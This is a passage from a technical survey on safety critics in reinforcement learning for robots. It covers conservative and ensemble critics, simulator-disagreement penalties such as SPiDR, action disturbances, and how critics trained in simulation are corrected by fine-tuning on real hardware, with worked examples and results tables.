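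The critic then filters the policy's actions. If an action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the policy draws another, up to 100 times. In practice the robot takes the candidate with the lowest estimate, even if every candidate is over the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues needed the cap because a critic that overestimates risk too much would reject every action, leaving the robot waiting forever. Taking the lowest of many estimates favors actions whose risk is underestimated, so some of the added caution only offsets this selection bias.

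In each round of training, the threshold is (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − previous round's failure rate). With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative. An exact critic never gives a negative value, so every action would fail the test and the robot would always take the action with the lowest estimate.

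Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the new policy's failure probability after each update. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

V_new is the chance that the new policy fails in an episode, and χ is the limit the designer chose. ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a finite sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the new policy's actions. This overestimate lowers the bound because the update must be more cautious to meet the limit. The last term accounts for changes in which states the robot reaches under the new policy. Its δ caps the size of each policy update, and its A is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

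The bound is too loose to be useful at the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take 2 as the worst case for A, which makes the last term about 2,800. Δ would have to exceed 28 to bring the bound back down to χ, which is impossible because the critic's outputs lie between 0 and 1. A is probably much smaller than 2 in practice, but even A = 0.001 makes the last term 1.4, and a probability can't exceed 1. The formula still shows how the parts of the method interact, but it has no term for a difference between simulator and robot because both policies act in the same environment.

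The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. A robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it in one task, and without pushing it out of a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. This was so difficult that every method started from a policy that could already stand. The conservative critic cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards.

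Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average number of failures dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, adding 1,000 labelled transitions to the buffer beforehand reduced failures further.

Those early failures do no damage when the critic is trained in simulation. How well the finished critic works on a real robot matters more, and these experiments did not test that, because each critic was trained and tested in the same simulator with no change in dynamics.

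### What the added caution depends on

The conservative term is easiest to analyse in the tabular case, where the critic stores a separate number for each state and action instead of using a network. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the result of one update:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The amount added, or padding, depends only on how often the current policy and the buffer's policy take the action. If the current policy takes an action twice as often as the buffer's policy did, the update adds α to the action's estimated risk. If it takes the action half as often, the update subtracts α/2. If the two policies match, the padding is zero for every action.

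Averaged over the current policy's actions, the padding is never negative. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify the average gap for reward critics as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. With the sign reversed, the average padding for a safety critic is

$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

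Kumar and colleagues prove their bound for the same average and state that it need not hold for each action, but a safety filter checks actions individually. Suppose a policy proposes a lunge 20% of the time, but the filter rejects most lunges, so they make up only 5% of the buffer. The next update adds 3α to the estimated risk of a lunge, which the filter already tends to reject, and subtracts about 0.16α from the estimates for the other actions, so the critic becomes slightly less cautious about the actions the filter accepts.

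The padding also passes into the targets for earlier steps, so small additions build up. With γ = 0.95, adding an average of 0.0015 at every state raises the critic's values by about 0.03.

For the falling robot from earlier, the critic value is exactly 0.019 in simulation but should be 0.087 on the real robot. Padding of 0.03 raises the estimate to 0.049. With a threshold of 0.06, the filter still accepts an action it should reject, which is a false-safe error. With a threshold of 0.04, the padding would correct the error. A larger α might raise the estimate above 0.087, or so high that the filter would hardly let the robot move. But the padding would be the same if the real robot fell ten times as often, because the formula contains only the two policies. If the policies match, the padding is zero and the estimate returns to 0.019, however wrong the simulator is.

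Successive policies are likely to become more similar as training settles. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the size of each policy update, and their condition for a guaranteed limit requires an ever larger α as the policies converge. A replay buffer that still contains old behaviour, or actions chosen by the filter, would preserve some of the overestimate. Still, a critic may overestimate risk least at the end of training, when engineers would move it to the real robot.

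Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. In the tabular formula, this hundredfold change would have a large effect unless the padding was already close to zero. Their filter may also explain the result, since it picks the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, and padding shared by all candidates doesn't affect that choice.

A simpler version of conservative Q-learning leaves out the correction for recorded actions. If the sign of its penalty is reversed, each update adds απ/π_b, which is always positive and equals α when the policies match. The added term therefore doesn't vanish, but it still contains no information about the real robot's dynamics.

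Padding can help with other causes of underestimated risk. It raises the estimates for actions that the policy has begun to favour but the data barely covers, which are also the actions most affected by a change of policy. It can also offset some of the bias from choosing actions with low estimates. These corrections don't require information about the real floor or motors, so they can be made entirely in simulation.

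### Ensembles and pessimistic tails

Engineers can also train several critics from different starting weights and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing data. Adding a multiple of the spread in their estimates to the average raises the combined risk estimate more where the critics disagree. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with one based on a 20-critic ensemble. The ensemble method also approached zero failures per episode in simulation, but took longer.

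All the critics in an ensemble can make the same error. Suppose 20 critics have each trained on millions of simulated steps by the falling robot, and their estimates average 0.019 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Adding two standard deviations raises the estimate only to 0.023, because all 20 have learned the same simulated physics. If the real dynamics pushed the robot into an unfamiliar posture, the estimates might diverge enough to trigger the alarm, but a slippery floor can be dangerous even in an ordinary posture.

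Results from reward critics indirectly suggest that ensembles can be too optimistic even when the dynamics do not change. The project page *Conservative Q-Learning* reports that ensembles trained on fixed datasets tended to overestimate the policy's reward, while conservative Q-learning's estimates stayed below it.

A *distributional critic* predicts a range of possible outcomes, not just their average. A designer can make it cautious by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. This works well when outcomes differ in severity, because it distinguishes an action that often causes a light bump from one that occasionally causes a violent crash.

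Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes helps much less when the signal records only whether the robot fell. If 4.9% of simulated walks end in a fall, the worst tenth includes all of those falls, so its average is 49%. Whenever the chance of a fall is below 10%, the calculation multiplies it by ten, which has the same effect on a filter as dividing the threshold by ten. The larger estimate may happen to exceed the real risk, but if no simulated walks end in a fall, it stays at zero.

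### Adding caution where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method by As and colleagues, bases its caution on the physics. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physical parameters, such as motor strength or friction, and compares the next states they predict. It then adds the disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

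The sum runs over the components of the state, such as joint angles and speeds, and the variance is across the n simulators. The weight λ sets how much the disagreement counts. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, the disagreement was greatest when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard. A small difference in the push then determines which way the pole falls.

In the falling example, a constant penalty of 0.0035 per step would raise the critic's value from 0.019 to just above the real value of 0.087. Unlike the extra risk that a conservative critic adds, this penalty remains when the current policy matches the policy that gathered the data. The critic's output is also no longer a failure probability, because it includes a penalty for uncertainty.

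As and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the cost limit in simulation with a large enough penalty also meets it on the real robot. The penalty is large enough if, at every state and action, it is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between a simulator and reality. Nobody can calculate that effect without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. To justify this, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators and that the simulated outcomes always vary by some minimum amount. Even then, their bound on the mismatch includes a remainder that the disagreement doesn't measure. Simulators that all omit the same kind of slip can agree and still be wrong.

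A transfer between two simulators suggests that a shared omission doesn't always cause failure. As and colleagues trained a race car with a simplified model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, then tested it with a model that included tyre forces. Of the methods they compared, only SPiDR met the cost limit. The simulators may have disagreed most during fast manoeuvres, when the missing tyre forces also matter most. Across all six of their simulated transfer tasks, SPiDR met the limit, while ordinary training with randomised physics exceeded it.

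The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions incurred higher costs. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost whenever a joint angle exceeded 75% of its limit. Such movements can make the legs collide, which may cause a fall or damage the robot. As and colleagues trained every policy in simulation, then ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

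On both robots, policies trained with ordinary randomised physics met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit. On the car, SPiDR's cautious policy also earned more reward, because the ordinary one drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward after transfer. SPiDR also met the limit on the Go1 when As and colleagues repeated the test with a different learning algorithm.

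These results are strong evidence that caution about dynamics can help whole policies on hardware, although the Go1's cost measured an early warning sign of damage rather than falls.

As and colleagues also used the real robots to choose λ. They recommend first finding values in simulation that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest of these values on the robot and reduce it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first policy needs no real training data, but the final balance between safety and performance depends on real trials. An initial λ that is too small could therefore cause violations before anyone can adjust it.

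A simpler approach is to lower the cost limit in simulation to leave room for error. When As and colleagues tried this, the real car still exceeded the original limit, even with the simulated limit set to zero. The training algorithm had failed to find a policy that met the zero limit in simulation. Lowering the limit also restricts the car as much in well-understood situations as in uncertain ones.

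They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an earlier method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes when the dynamics are uncertain. This is the closest hardware test of a pessimistic tail. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. But RAMU trained in a single simulated environment without randomised physics, which As and colleagues think was the main reason for its poor result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a pessimistic tail would fail when combined with randomised physics.

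### Disturbing the robot's actions

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) disturb the robot's actions during training. Sometimes they mix random noise into each action, and sometimes a second network chooses disturbances that increase the cost. Both stand in for changes in dynamics. A weak motor, for example, has much the same effect as a command smaller than intended.

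A critic trained with disturbances in simulation would learn the risk of a disturbed robot. If the disturbances raised the falling robot's simulated risk from 0.001 to 0.006 per step, its exact critic value would rise from 0.019 to 0.102, above the real value of 0.087. If they raised the risk only to 0.003, the critic value would be 0.054, which is still too low.

Zubia and colleagues tested whole policies, not critics, and only in simulation. Each policy steered a small robot around obstacles under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. The table compares policies trained without noise to policies trained with a noise weight of 0.29. Lower costs are better.

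| Task | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed obstacle | 805 | 3 | 317 | 0.1 |
| Five obstacles | 863 | 96 | 269 | 18 |
| Eight obstacles and eight movable vases | 537 | 859 | 89 | 168 |

Noise nearly eliminated the cost in the simplest task but increased it in the hardest. The figures come from one batch of policies, and Zubia and colleagues warn against using them to choose the best noise level. A weight of 0.12, for instance, reduced the worst cost in the hardest task to 90 but raised it to 874 in the simplest.

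Zubia and colleagues then used these policies as guides for a new policy learning to reach a goal. Whenever the learner incurred a cost, the guide took over. In the five-obstacle task, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, the guide trained with noise made learning almost completely safe from the first round, unlike a guide trained without it. But one policy that kept its own costs low under changed physics protected the learner very poorly in the worst conditions. They note that a policy that does nothing may be perfectly safe without helping the learner.

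### The price of caution

A cautious critic can also stop a robot from completing its task. In the LEAP-hand study, even an ordinary critic's interventions reduced the simulated hand's successful goals by more than a tenth, and a critic trained to overestimate risk would probably have intervened more often.

Training the critic to overestimate risk can also slow learning. A policy penalised for estimated risk learns from how the estimate changes between actions. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics often shrink these differences. If every nearby action has an estimated risk close to 1, the estimates no longer indicate which actions are safer.

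Bethell and colleagues' alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, gives the conservative term a different weight for each recorded transition. The weight increases with the critic's uncertainty, which they measure by how strongly the transition would influence the network's parameters. The weight doubles if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, the method also moves the estimates for the most uncertain cases towards those for similar cases where the critic is less uncertain.

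Bethell and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks, and the table gives the average cost per episode. The first four tasks involve a car avoiding hazards, FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit.

| Task (cost limit) | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
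| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The conservative critic had a lower cost than the ordinary one in only two of the six tasks, so training for overestimation didn't reliably make the robot safer. The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic in five tasks and earned more reward in four. The reduction in violations of about 40% in its abstract seems to come from comparing it with no safety critic in CarButton1, where the conservative critic had an even lower cost. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded the cost limit in four tasks.

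The new method's clearest advantage was in the slopes of its risk estimates. Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted cost with the true hazards in CarGoal2. The slope error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new method. The conservative critic was best at reproducing the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new method. The conservative critic could therefore be useful for raising an alarm but give a policy poor guidance on how to avoid danger.

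Neither result measures calibration, and overestimating risk can reduce false-safe errors while making calibration worse. Suppose a critic correctly rates 800 walks at 1% risk but rates another 200 at 4% when their true risk is 8%. The filter accepts any walk rated at 5% or below. The table shows the effect of adding the same amount to every rating.

| Added to every rating | Rating when true risk is 1% | Rating when true risk is 8% | False-safe cases | Safe walks rejected | Calibration error |
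|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 4% | 200 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 3 percentage points | 4% | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 5 percentage points | 6% | 9% | 0 | 800 | 0.042 |

Adding 3 points removes every false-safe error, but the calibration error more than triples because the 800 correct ratings are now wrong. Adding 5 points makes the robot reject everything. For a filter with a fixed threshold, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% has the same effect as adding 3 points but leaves the ratings unchanged. An engineer who wants both a cautious filter and meaningful probabilities could therefore lower the threshold instead.

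Uniform padding also can't correct a wrong ranking. If the critic rated the dangerous walks at 0.5% risk and the harmless ones at 1%, any addition large enough to reject the dangerous walks would reject the harmless ones too. The critic would have to be more cautious in some situations than in others, and the situations that are more dangerous on the real robot can't be identified from simulated data alone.

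## How does fine-tuning on hardware correct the critic?

Fine-tuning corrects a critic by adding transitions from the real robot to its training data. If the robot falls after taking an action the critic rated safe, further training raises the critic's risk estimate for that action and, more slowly, for the steps before it. Correcting these false-safe errors therefore requires real falls. Fine-tuning is much less effective at correcting false alarms, because a robot that never takes the actions its critic rejects collects no data showing that they are harmless.

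No published experiment appears to have taken a safety critic trained in a physics simulator, updated it on the real robot and measured whether its risk estimates became more accurate. The most thorough hardware studies fine-tune reward critics, and the hardware studies that update a safety critic from recorded failures started with real data rather than simulation.

### One fall, step by step

Suppose a real robot leans back, slips, topples and hits the floor in consecutive control steps. The simulated floor had more grip, so the critic rates the lean, the slip and the topple at 0.02 each. It already gives a fallen robot a value of 1, because the simulated robot fell often. For each recorded step, the training program computes a target y from the safety Bellman equation and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

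$$Q \leftarrow Q + \beta\,(y - Q), \qquad y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q_{\text{next}}$$

With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the topple but only 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for the slip, because the critic still rates the topple as safe. The first pass over the data therefore raises only the last estimate before the fall. The table shows the estimates if β is 0.5 and each pass uses the values from the previous pass.

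| Pass | Lean | Slip | Topple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

With a risk threshold of 0.1, the filter would stop the topple after one pass, the slip after two and the lean after three. A robot that is already toppling may be impossible to save, so the estimate for the lean matters most for recovery, but it is the last to change.

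Real training is slower than this because the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network. In most of their Recovery RL experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues moved the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update, so it takes about 140 updates to close half of a gap between the two. In their simulated manipulation tasks, they moved it only 0.02% of the way, so the same change takes about 3,500 updates. The delay applies again at each earlier step before the fall.

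The network's output layer can also slow the correction of a confident mistake. Thananjeyan and colleagues pass the critic's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1 and is almost flat near both ends. With a squared error, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is proportional to (Q − y)Q(1 − Q), where Q is the critic's estimate and y is the target. For a target of 0.95, this gradient is about six times smaller at an estimate of 0.02 than at 0.5, although the error is about twice as large. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates and probably offsets much of this.

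A single fall is also weak evidence of how likely a fall is. If leaning back ends in a fall one time in five, the correct value for the lean is about 0.2 × 0.95³ = 0.17. While the buffer contains one fall and no safe leans, the estimate keeps climbing towards 0.86, and it drops only as the robot records safe leans. A network also raises its estimates for similar postures. A handful of falls could not correct thousands of states without this generalisation, but it can also make the critic reject harmless postures.

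### What the old simulated data does

Engineers have to decide whether to keep the simulated transitions in the replay buffer during fine-tuning. Recovery RL keeps its pretraining data, adds new transitions to the same buffer and draws a batch of 1,000 after every control step. If it samples uniformly, a given new transition appears in about one batch in six when the buffer starts with the 6,000 pretraining transitions used on the surgical arm. With a million simulated transitions in the buffer, it would appear in about one batch in a thousand.

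If the same situation appears in both simulated and real data, the critic learns the average. In the earlier example of the falling robot, the chance of falling per step is 0.001 in simulation and 0.005 in reality, with γ = 0.95. The table gives the value a critic would learn from different mixtures of the two kinds of data.

| Share of real transitions | Average chance of falling per step | Critic value |
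|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.0014 | 0.026 |
| 30% | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.0030 | 0.054 |
| 90% | 0.0046 | 0.080 |
| 100% | 0.0050 | 0.087 |

With a threshold of 0.04, the filter keeps accepting these steps until real transitions make up about 30% of the training data. If the buffer holds a million simulated transitions and training samples uniformly from it, reaching 30% takes about 430,000 real steps. At 50 steps a second, the robot would have to walk for about 2.4 hours and would fall more than 2,000 times.

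Discarding the simulated data can make the critic underestimate risk. This robot has a 37% chance of getting through its first 200 real steps without a fall. A critic trained only on those steps would receive no failure signal, so every target would be 0.95 times the next estimate, and all the estimates would shrink towards zero. Even in an equal mix with simulated data, 200 real steps without a fall would lower the value from 0.019 to 0.009, further from the correct 0.087. A working recovery policy makes such runs more common because it prevents many of the falls the critic would otherwise learn from. Including old data that contains failures keeps the estimates from collapsing.

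In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in a simulated navigation task. Policies pretrained mostly on safe data became too aggressive and often broke the safety limits, while policies pretrained mostly on unsafe data became too cautious. The team attributes this to the method's learned world model, which predicts costs poorly when the data is unbalanced.

### Recovery RL without its updates

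Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time in a simulated task where an arm lifts a block out of a group without toppling any. Removing the pretraining of the critic and recovery policy hurt performance badly. Keeping the pretraining but switching off later updates to both hurt it far less. The method still worked well when they cut the offline pretraining set from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and got clearly worse only below that. The full set contained 363 violations, so 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 at the same rate.

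The test doesn't show that a critic needs few updates after transfer from simulation. The offline data came from the same simulated environment in which the arm then learned its task, so there was no simulation-to-reality gap to correct. A pretrained critic that already describes the right dynamics has little to gain from further updates. The test also froze the recovery policy along with the critic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's own updates.

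The two hardware experiments don't fill this gap because neither included a version without online updates. Besides the obstacle task, the surgical arm had to reach a target while staying out of an invisible forbidden zone, and Recovery RL again beat both alternatives.

### A frozen critic after a change of physics

*SLowRL* (March 2026) compares a frozen critic with an adapted one, though the critic estimates reward, not risk. The paper tests trotting and jumping on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It trains the policy in one simulator, IsaacSim, then transfers it either to a second simulator, MuJoCo, or to the real robot. MuJoCo computes contact forces differently from IsaacSim and ran in real time, as a real robot must.

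The method doesn't retrain the whole network. It freezes each layer's weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In the version that worked best, B has one column and A has one row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this means training 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The product BA starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation.

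The learning algorithm compares the result of each action with the critic's prediction. The difference, called the *advantage*, determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. In the transfer between simulators, a frozen critic kept predicting results for the first simulator, and the policy never converged on a good gait. The critic's final loss was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when both networks adapted. *SLowRL* describes this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 29. If the loss is a mean squared error, the frozen critic's typical error was about five times as large. Part of the difference may come from the policies, because the two runs ended with different gaits, so the critics evaluated different states.

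This evidence is indirect, but the same mechanism would affect a safety critic whose estimates penalise the policy during training. If the critic is frozen, as in SQRL, the policy learns to avoid the simulator's dangers instead of the real ones. A frozen critic used only to veto actions would not distort the learning signal in that way, but it would keep making the same mistaken vetoes.

The paper also counts failures (falls, collisions and violated joint limits) during fine-tuning. The safety system in these experiments is a trigger based on the robot's state, such as its body pitch or roll. When the trigger fires, a recovery policy trained in simulation takes over. The table gives the average count over four runs.

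| Fine-tuning method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no safety system | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, safety system | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction, safety system | 0.0 | 2.0 |

For jumping with all weights fine-tuned and the safety system on, the paper's text gives 27 failures, while its table gives 17.5. The text also claims no failures for the small correction. The counts probably come from the transfer between simulators, since the hardware comparison has no version without a safety system. According to the table, the safety system halved the failures in trotting and cut those in jumping by three quarters, and the small correction removed most of the rest. The researchers deliberately started from a fragile policy, which large updates easily disrupt.

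During 60 minutes of fine-tuning the jump on the real robot, average reward rose from −19 to −7 with the small correction, but levelled off near −15 when all the weights were retrained. The paper doesn't report separate failure counts for this run or include a hardware run with a frozen critic. Between simulators, the small correction recovered the original performance 38% sooner for trotting and 55% sooner for jumping. Corrections with more columns and rows were slower and did no better even after 230 minutes. A simple adjustment may therefore be enough to correct for the difference between two sets of dynamics, at least for one task on flat ground. If the same held for risk, a safety critic would benefit, because a few real falls provide too little data to determine many thousands of weights.

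In the paper's discussion of limitations, the researchers report that learning the safe region purely in simulation is "often ineffective" because the critic's boundaries do not match real contact dynamics. They therefore designed the region by hand, and they name learning it on the hardware as future work. They publish no error rates for the simulated boundaries, so the claim rests on their experience. Still, they had a fine-tuning method ready and chose not to rely on a learned safety boundary.

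### A hundred training runs on three robots

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examined which design choices keep this kind of fine-tuning stable. The study used ordinary reward critics rather than safety critics, and people handled safety and resets. In more than 100 training runs on hardware, a Franka arm picked up a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 followed walking commands, and a remote-controlled car parked at a target. All three simulation-trained policies did worse on the real robots than in simulation.

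Continuing to train in the usual way often made performance even worse. When the critic overestimates the reward of an action under the real dynamics, the policy takes that action more often. This leads the robot into situations that the critic's training covered even less well, where its errors are larger. As and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed in a transfer between two simulated versions of the car. Under standard training, the critic developed widespread overestimates as performance fell. Their more careful procedure kept most errors close to zero.

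A safety critic could go through the same spiral with the sign reversed, but each correction would then require a failure, not just a poor reward.

As and colleagues explain the spiral with a *two-timescale* analysis, in which the critic and the policy learn at different speeds. For any fixed policy and replay buffer, there is a set of critic weights on which training would eventually settle. Moving to the real robot shifts that set, and so does every change to the policy. Let e be the distance between the critic's current weights and the ones it is heading for. If each critic update shrinks this distance by a factor q below 1, then M updates shrink it by q^M. The resulting error in the next policy update is at most

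$$\beta_\pi \, C \, q^M \, \lVert e \rVert$$

where β_π is the policy's learning rate and C measures how strongly the critic's weights affect the policy's update. With q = 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave 12%. As and colleagues update the policy once for every 20 critic updates, and in tests between simulators they also reduced its learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. With q = 0.9, the two changes together would make the bound more than 200 times smaller. The analysis holds only near the settling point, and nobody knows q for a real robot. It also describes how closely the critic follows its training data, which may itself be wrong. A critic that has settled perfectly on a buffer full of simulated transitions still has the simulator's errors.

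These delayed policy updates made the largest difference on hardware. When As and colleagues updated the policy after every critic update and used the same learning rate for both, none of the three robots improved.

They also tested a *warm start*, in which the robot fills the buffer with real transitions by running its simulation-trained policy unchanged before learning begins. The arm and the Go1 collected 5,000 transitions this way and the car 1,250. Without a warm start, performance dropped clearly on the Go1 and the car, but the arm still learned well. A warm start didn't make up for updating the policy too often. For a safety critic, a warm start would also show how often the unmodified policy fails, although those failures would happen on the physical robot.

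The third part of the method is retained replay, which keeps old and new data in separate buffers and sets how much of each batch comes from each. This keeps a million simulated transitions from crowding out the real ones. As and colleagues start with equal shares and gradually move to new data alone. In one test, they kept the simulator's replay buffer and phased it out over five episodes, which made learning faster and more stable even without a warm start. In another, the old data came from earlier runs on the same real robot, and learning improved with each run. Starting with 90% new data instead of 10% sped up learning but made it less stable.

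Phasing out simulated data suits a reward critic, because every real step carries information about reward. With a safety critic, the simulated falls might be gone from the training batches before the robot has recorded enough real ones. An engineer could keep a small share of simulated failures in the batches for longer, though this would also keep some of the simulator's bias. None of the runs tested this.

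The study updated the critic only between episodes, 1,250 times after each one. An episode lasted 250 steps on the arm and the car and 1,000 on the Go1. A safety critic trained on this schedule would repeat a false-safe error until the episode ended, even if the first few steps had revealed it. Recovery RL updates after every step, but a single update rarely changes much. The arm became almost perfectly reliable at its task after about ten minutes of training, which shows how quickly a critic and policy can adapt when informative data is plentiful.

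### Keeping the simulated values as a guide

Freezing the critic doesn't always prevent adaptation. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, deliberately left their simulated value function unchanged while the policy learned on a real Franka arm. The value function V_sim estimates future reward from each state. They add its change over one step to the ordinary reward:

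$$\bar r = r + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

An action therefore earns extra reward if it takes the arm to a state that looked more promising in simulation. The policy plans only one to four steps ahead under the real dynamics and relies on V_sim beyond that. Even if the simulator models the force of a hammer blow incorrectly, it can still show that the hammer should be above the nail before it comes down.

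The arm learned to hammer a nail and push objects with 100% success within an hour, and to insert a table leg with 70% success within two hours. Simulation-trained policies had done poorly on all these tasks without fine-tuning, and standard fine-tuning methods learned more slowly or failed.

The underlying condition is that V_sim must be *improvable* in reality. From every state, some real action must lead, on average, to a state that V_sim rates highly enough for the robot to keep making progress. This can hold even if the values themselves are badly wrong, as long as they put the states in a useful order. Yin and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall then has a limit of the order of

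$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha H + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

where H is the number of steps planned ahead, ε is the largest error in V_sim, and α is the error of any dynamics model learned from real data. Planning further ahead reduces the reliance on V_sim but gives errors in the learned model more time to accumulate.

A frozen network helped in Yin and colleagues' study, but the frozen critic in *SLowRL* failed. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so it is hard to say exactly why the results differed. But Yin and colleagues designed the learning problem around a fixed guide and short plans, whereas the Go2's algorithm was designed for a critic that is updated as the policy changes.

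A recovery policy that searches for the lowest-risk action only needs the critic to rank actions usefully by risk, but a filter with a fixed threshold depends on the risk values themselves. A frozen simulation-trained critic might therefore remain useful for choosing recovery actions after its threshold has become unreliable.

### Methods that update a safety critic

*FOSP* updates its safety critics on hardware. Cao and colleagues trained a Franka arm to reach a target without touching obstacles. The critics estimate future cost, to which each step of a collision adds 1, and they learn partly inside a world model that predicts camera images. The pretraining data were 200 movements that people steered by hand on the real arm, 50 of which involved a collision. The arm then attempted the task in three new arrangements with different obstacles or targets. After every attempt, the program added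 the recording to the buffer and updated the world model, the cost critics and a new policy, while the original policy stayed frozen as a fallback.

The table shows the share of attempts with a collision, and then the share that reached the target, from 20 tests per task.

| Task | Collisions before fine-tuning | During | After | Success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
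| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Across the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60. If the tests were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The arm still collided in 40% to 45% of attempts while learning. That rate is tolerable for an arm touching small blocks but would not be tolerable for a humanoid on stairs.

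Cao and colleagues report a result for the whole system, but not whether the cost critics' predictions became more accurate. At each step, the robot chose at random between two policies' actions, favoring the one with more estimated reward and less estimated cost. With the published settings, that preference could never exceed about 55 to 45, so most of the improvement must have come through training the new policy. All the critics' data came from real arms and cameras, so the experiment shows adaptation to new obstacles rather than correction of errors learned in simulation.

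Another approach recalculates safety from a physical model instead of waiting for failures. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, start with an approximate function that gives each state a safety margin, positive when safe. The starting function can come from learning and may even be unsafe. The program then looks for states where the margin would shrink despite the best possible control, assuming the worst disturbance within known limits, and lowers their values:

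$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h(x) + \Delta \,\min\{0,\; \dot h^*(x)\}$$

Here ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes under that best control and worst disturbance, and Δ is the size of the update. Repeating the update spreads a newly discovered danger to the states that lead to it, much as the safety Bellman equation does, but requires no recorded accident. Ground vehicles and quadcopters used the method in real time to adapt to new obstacles and unexpected wind. Its guarantee depends on a correct model and correct limits on the disturbance. Computing the margin on a grid also becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, and a walking robot with twelve joints has far more.

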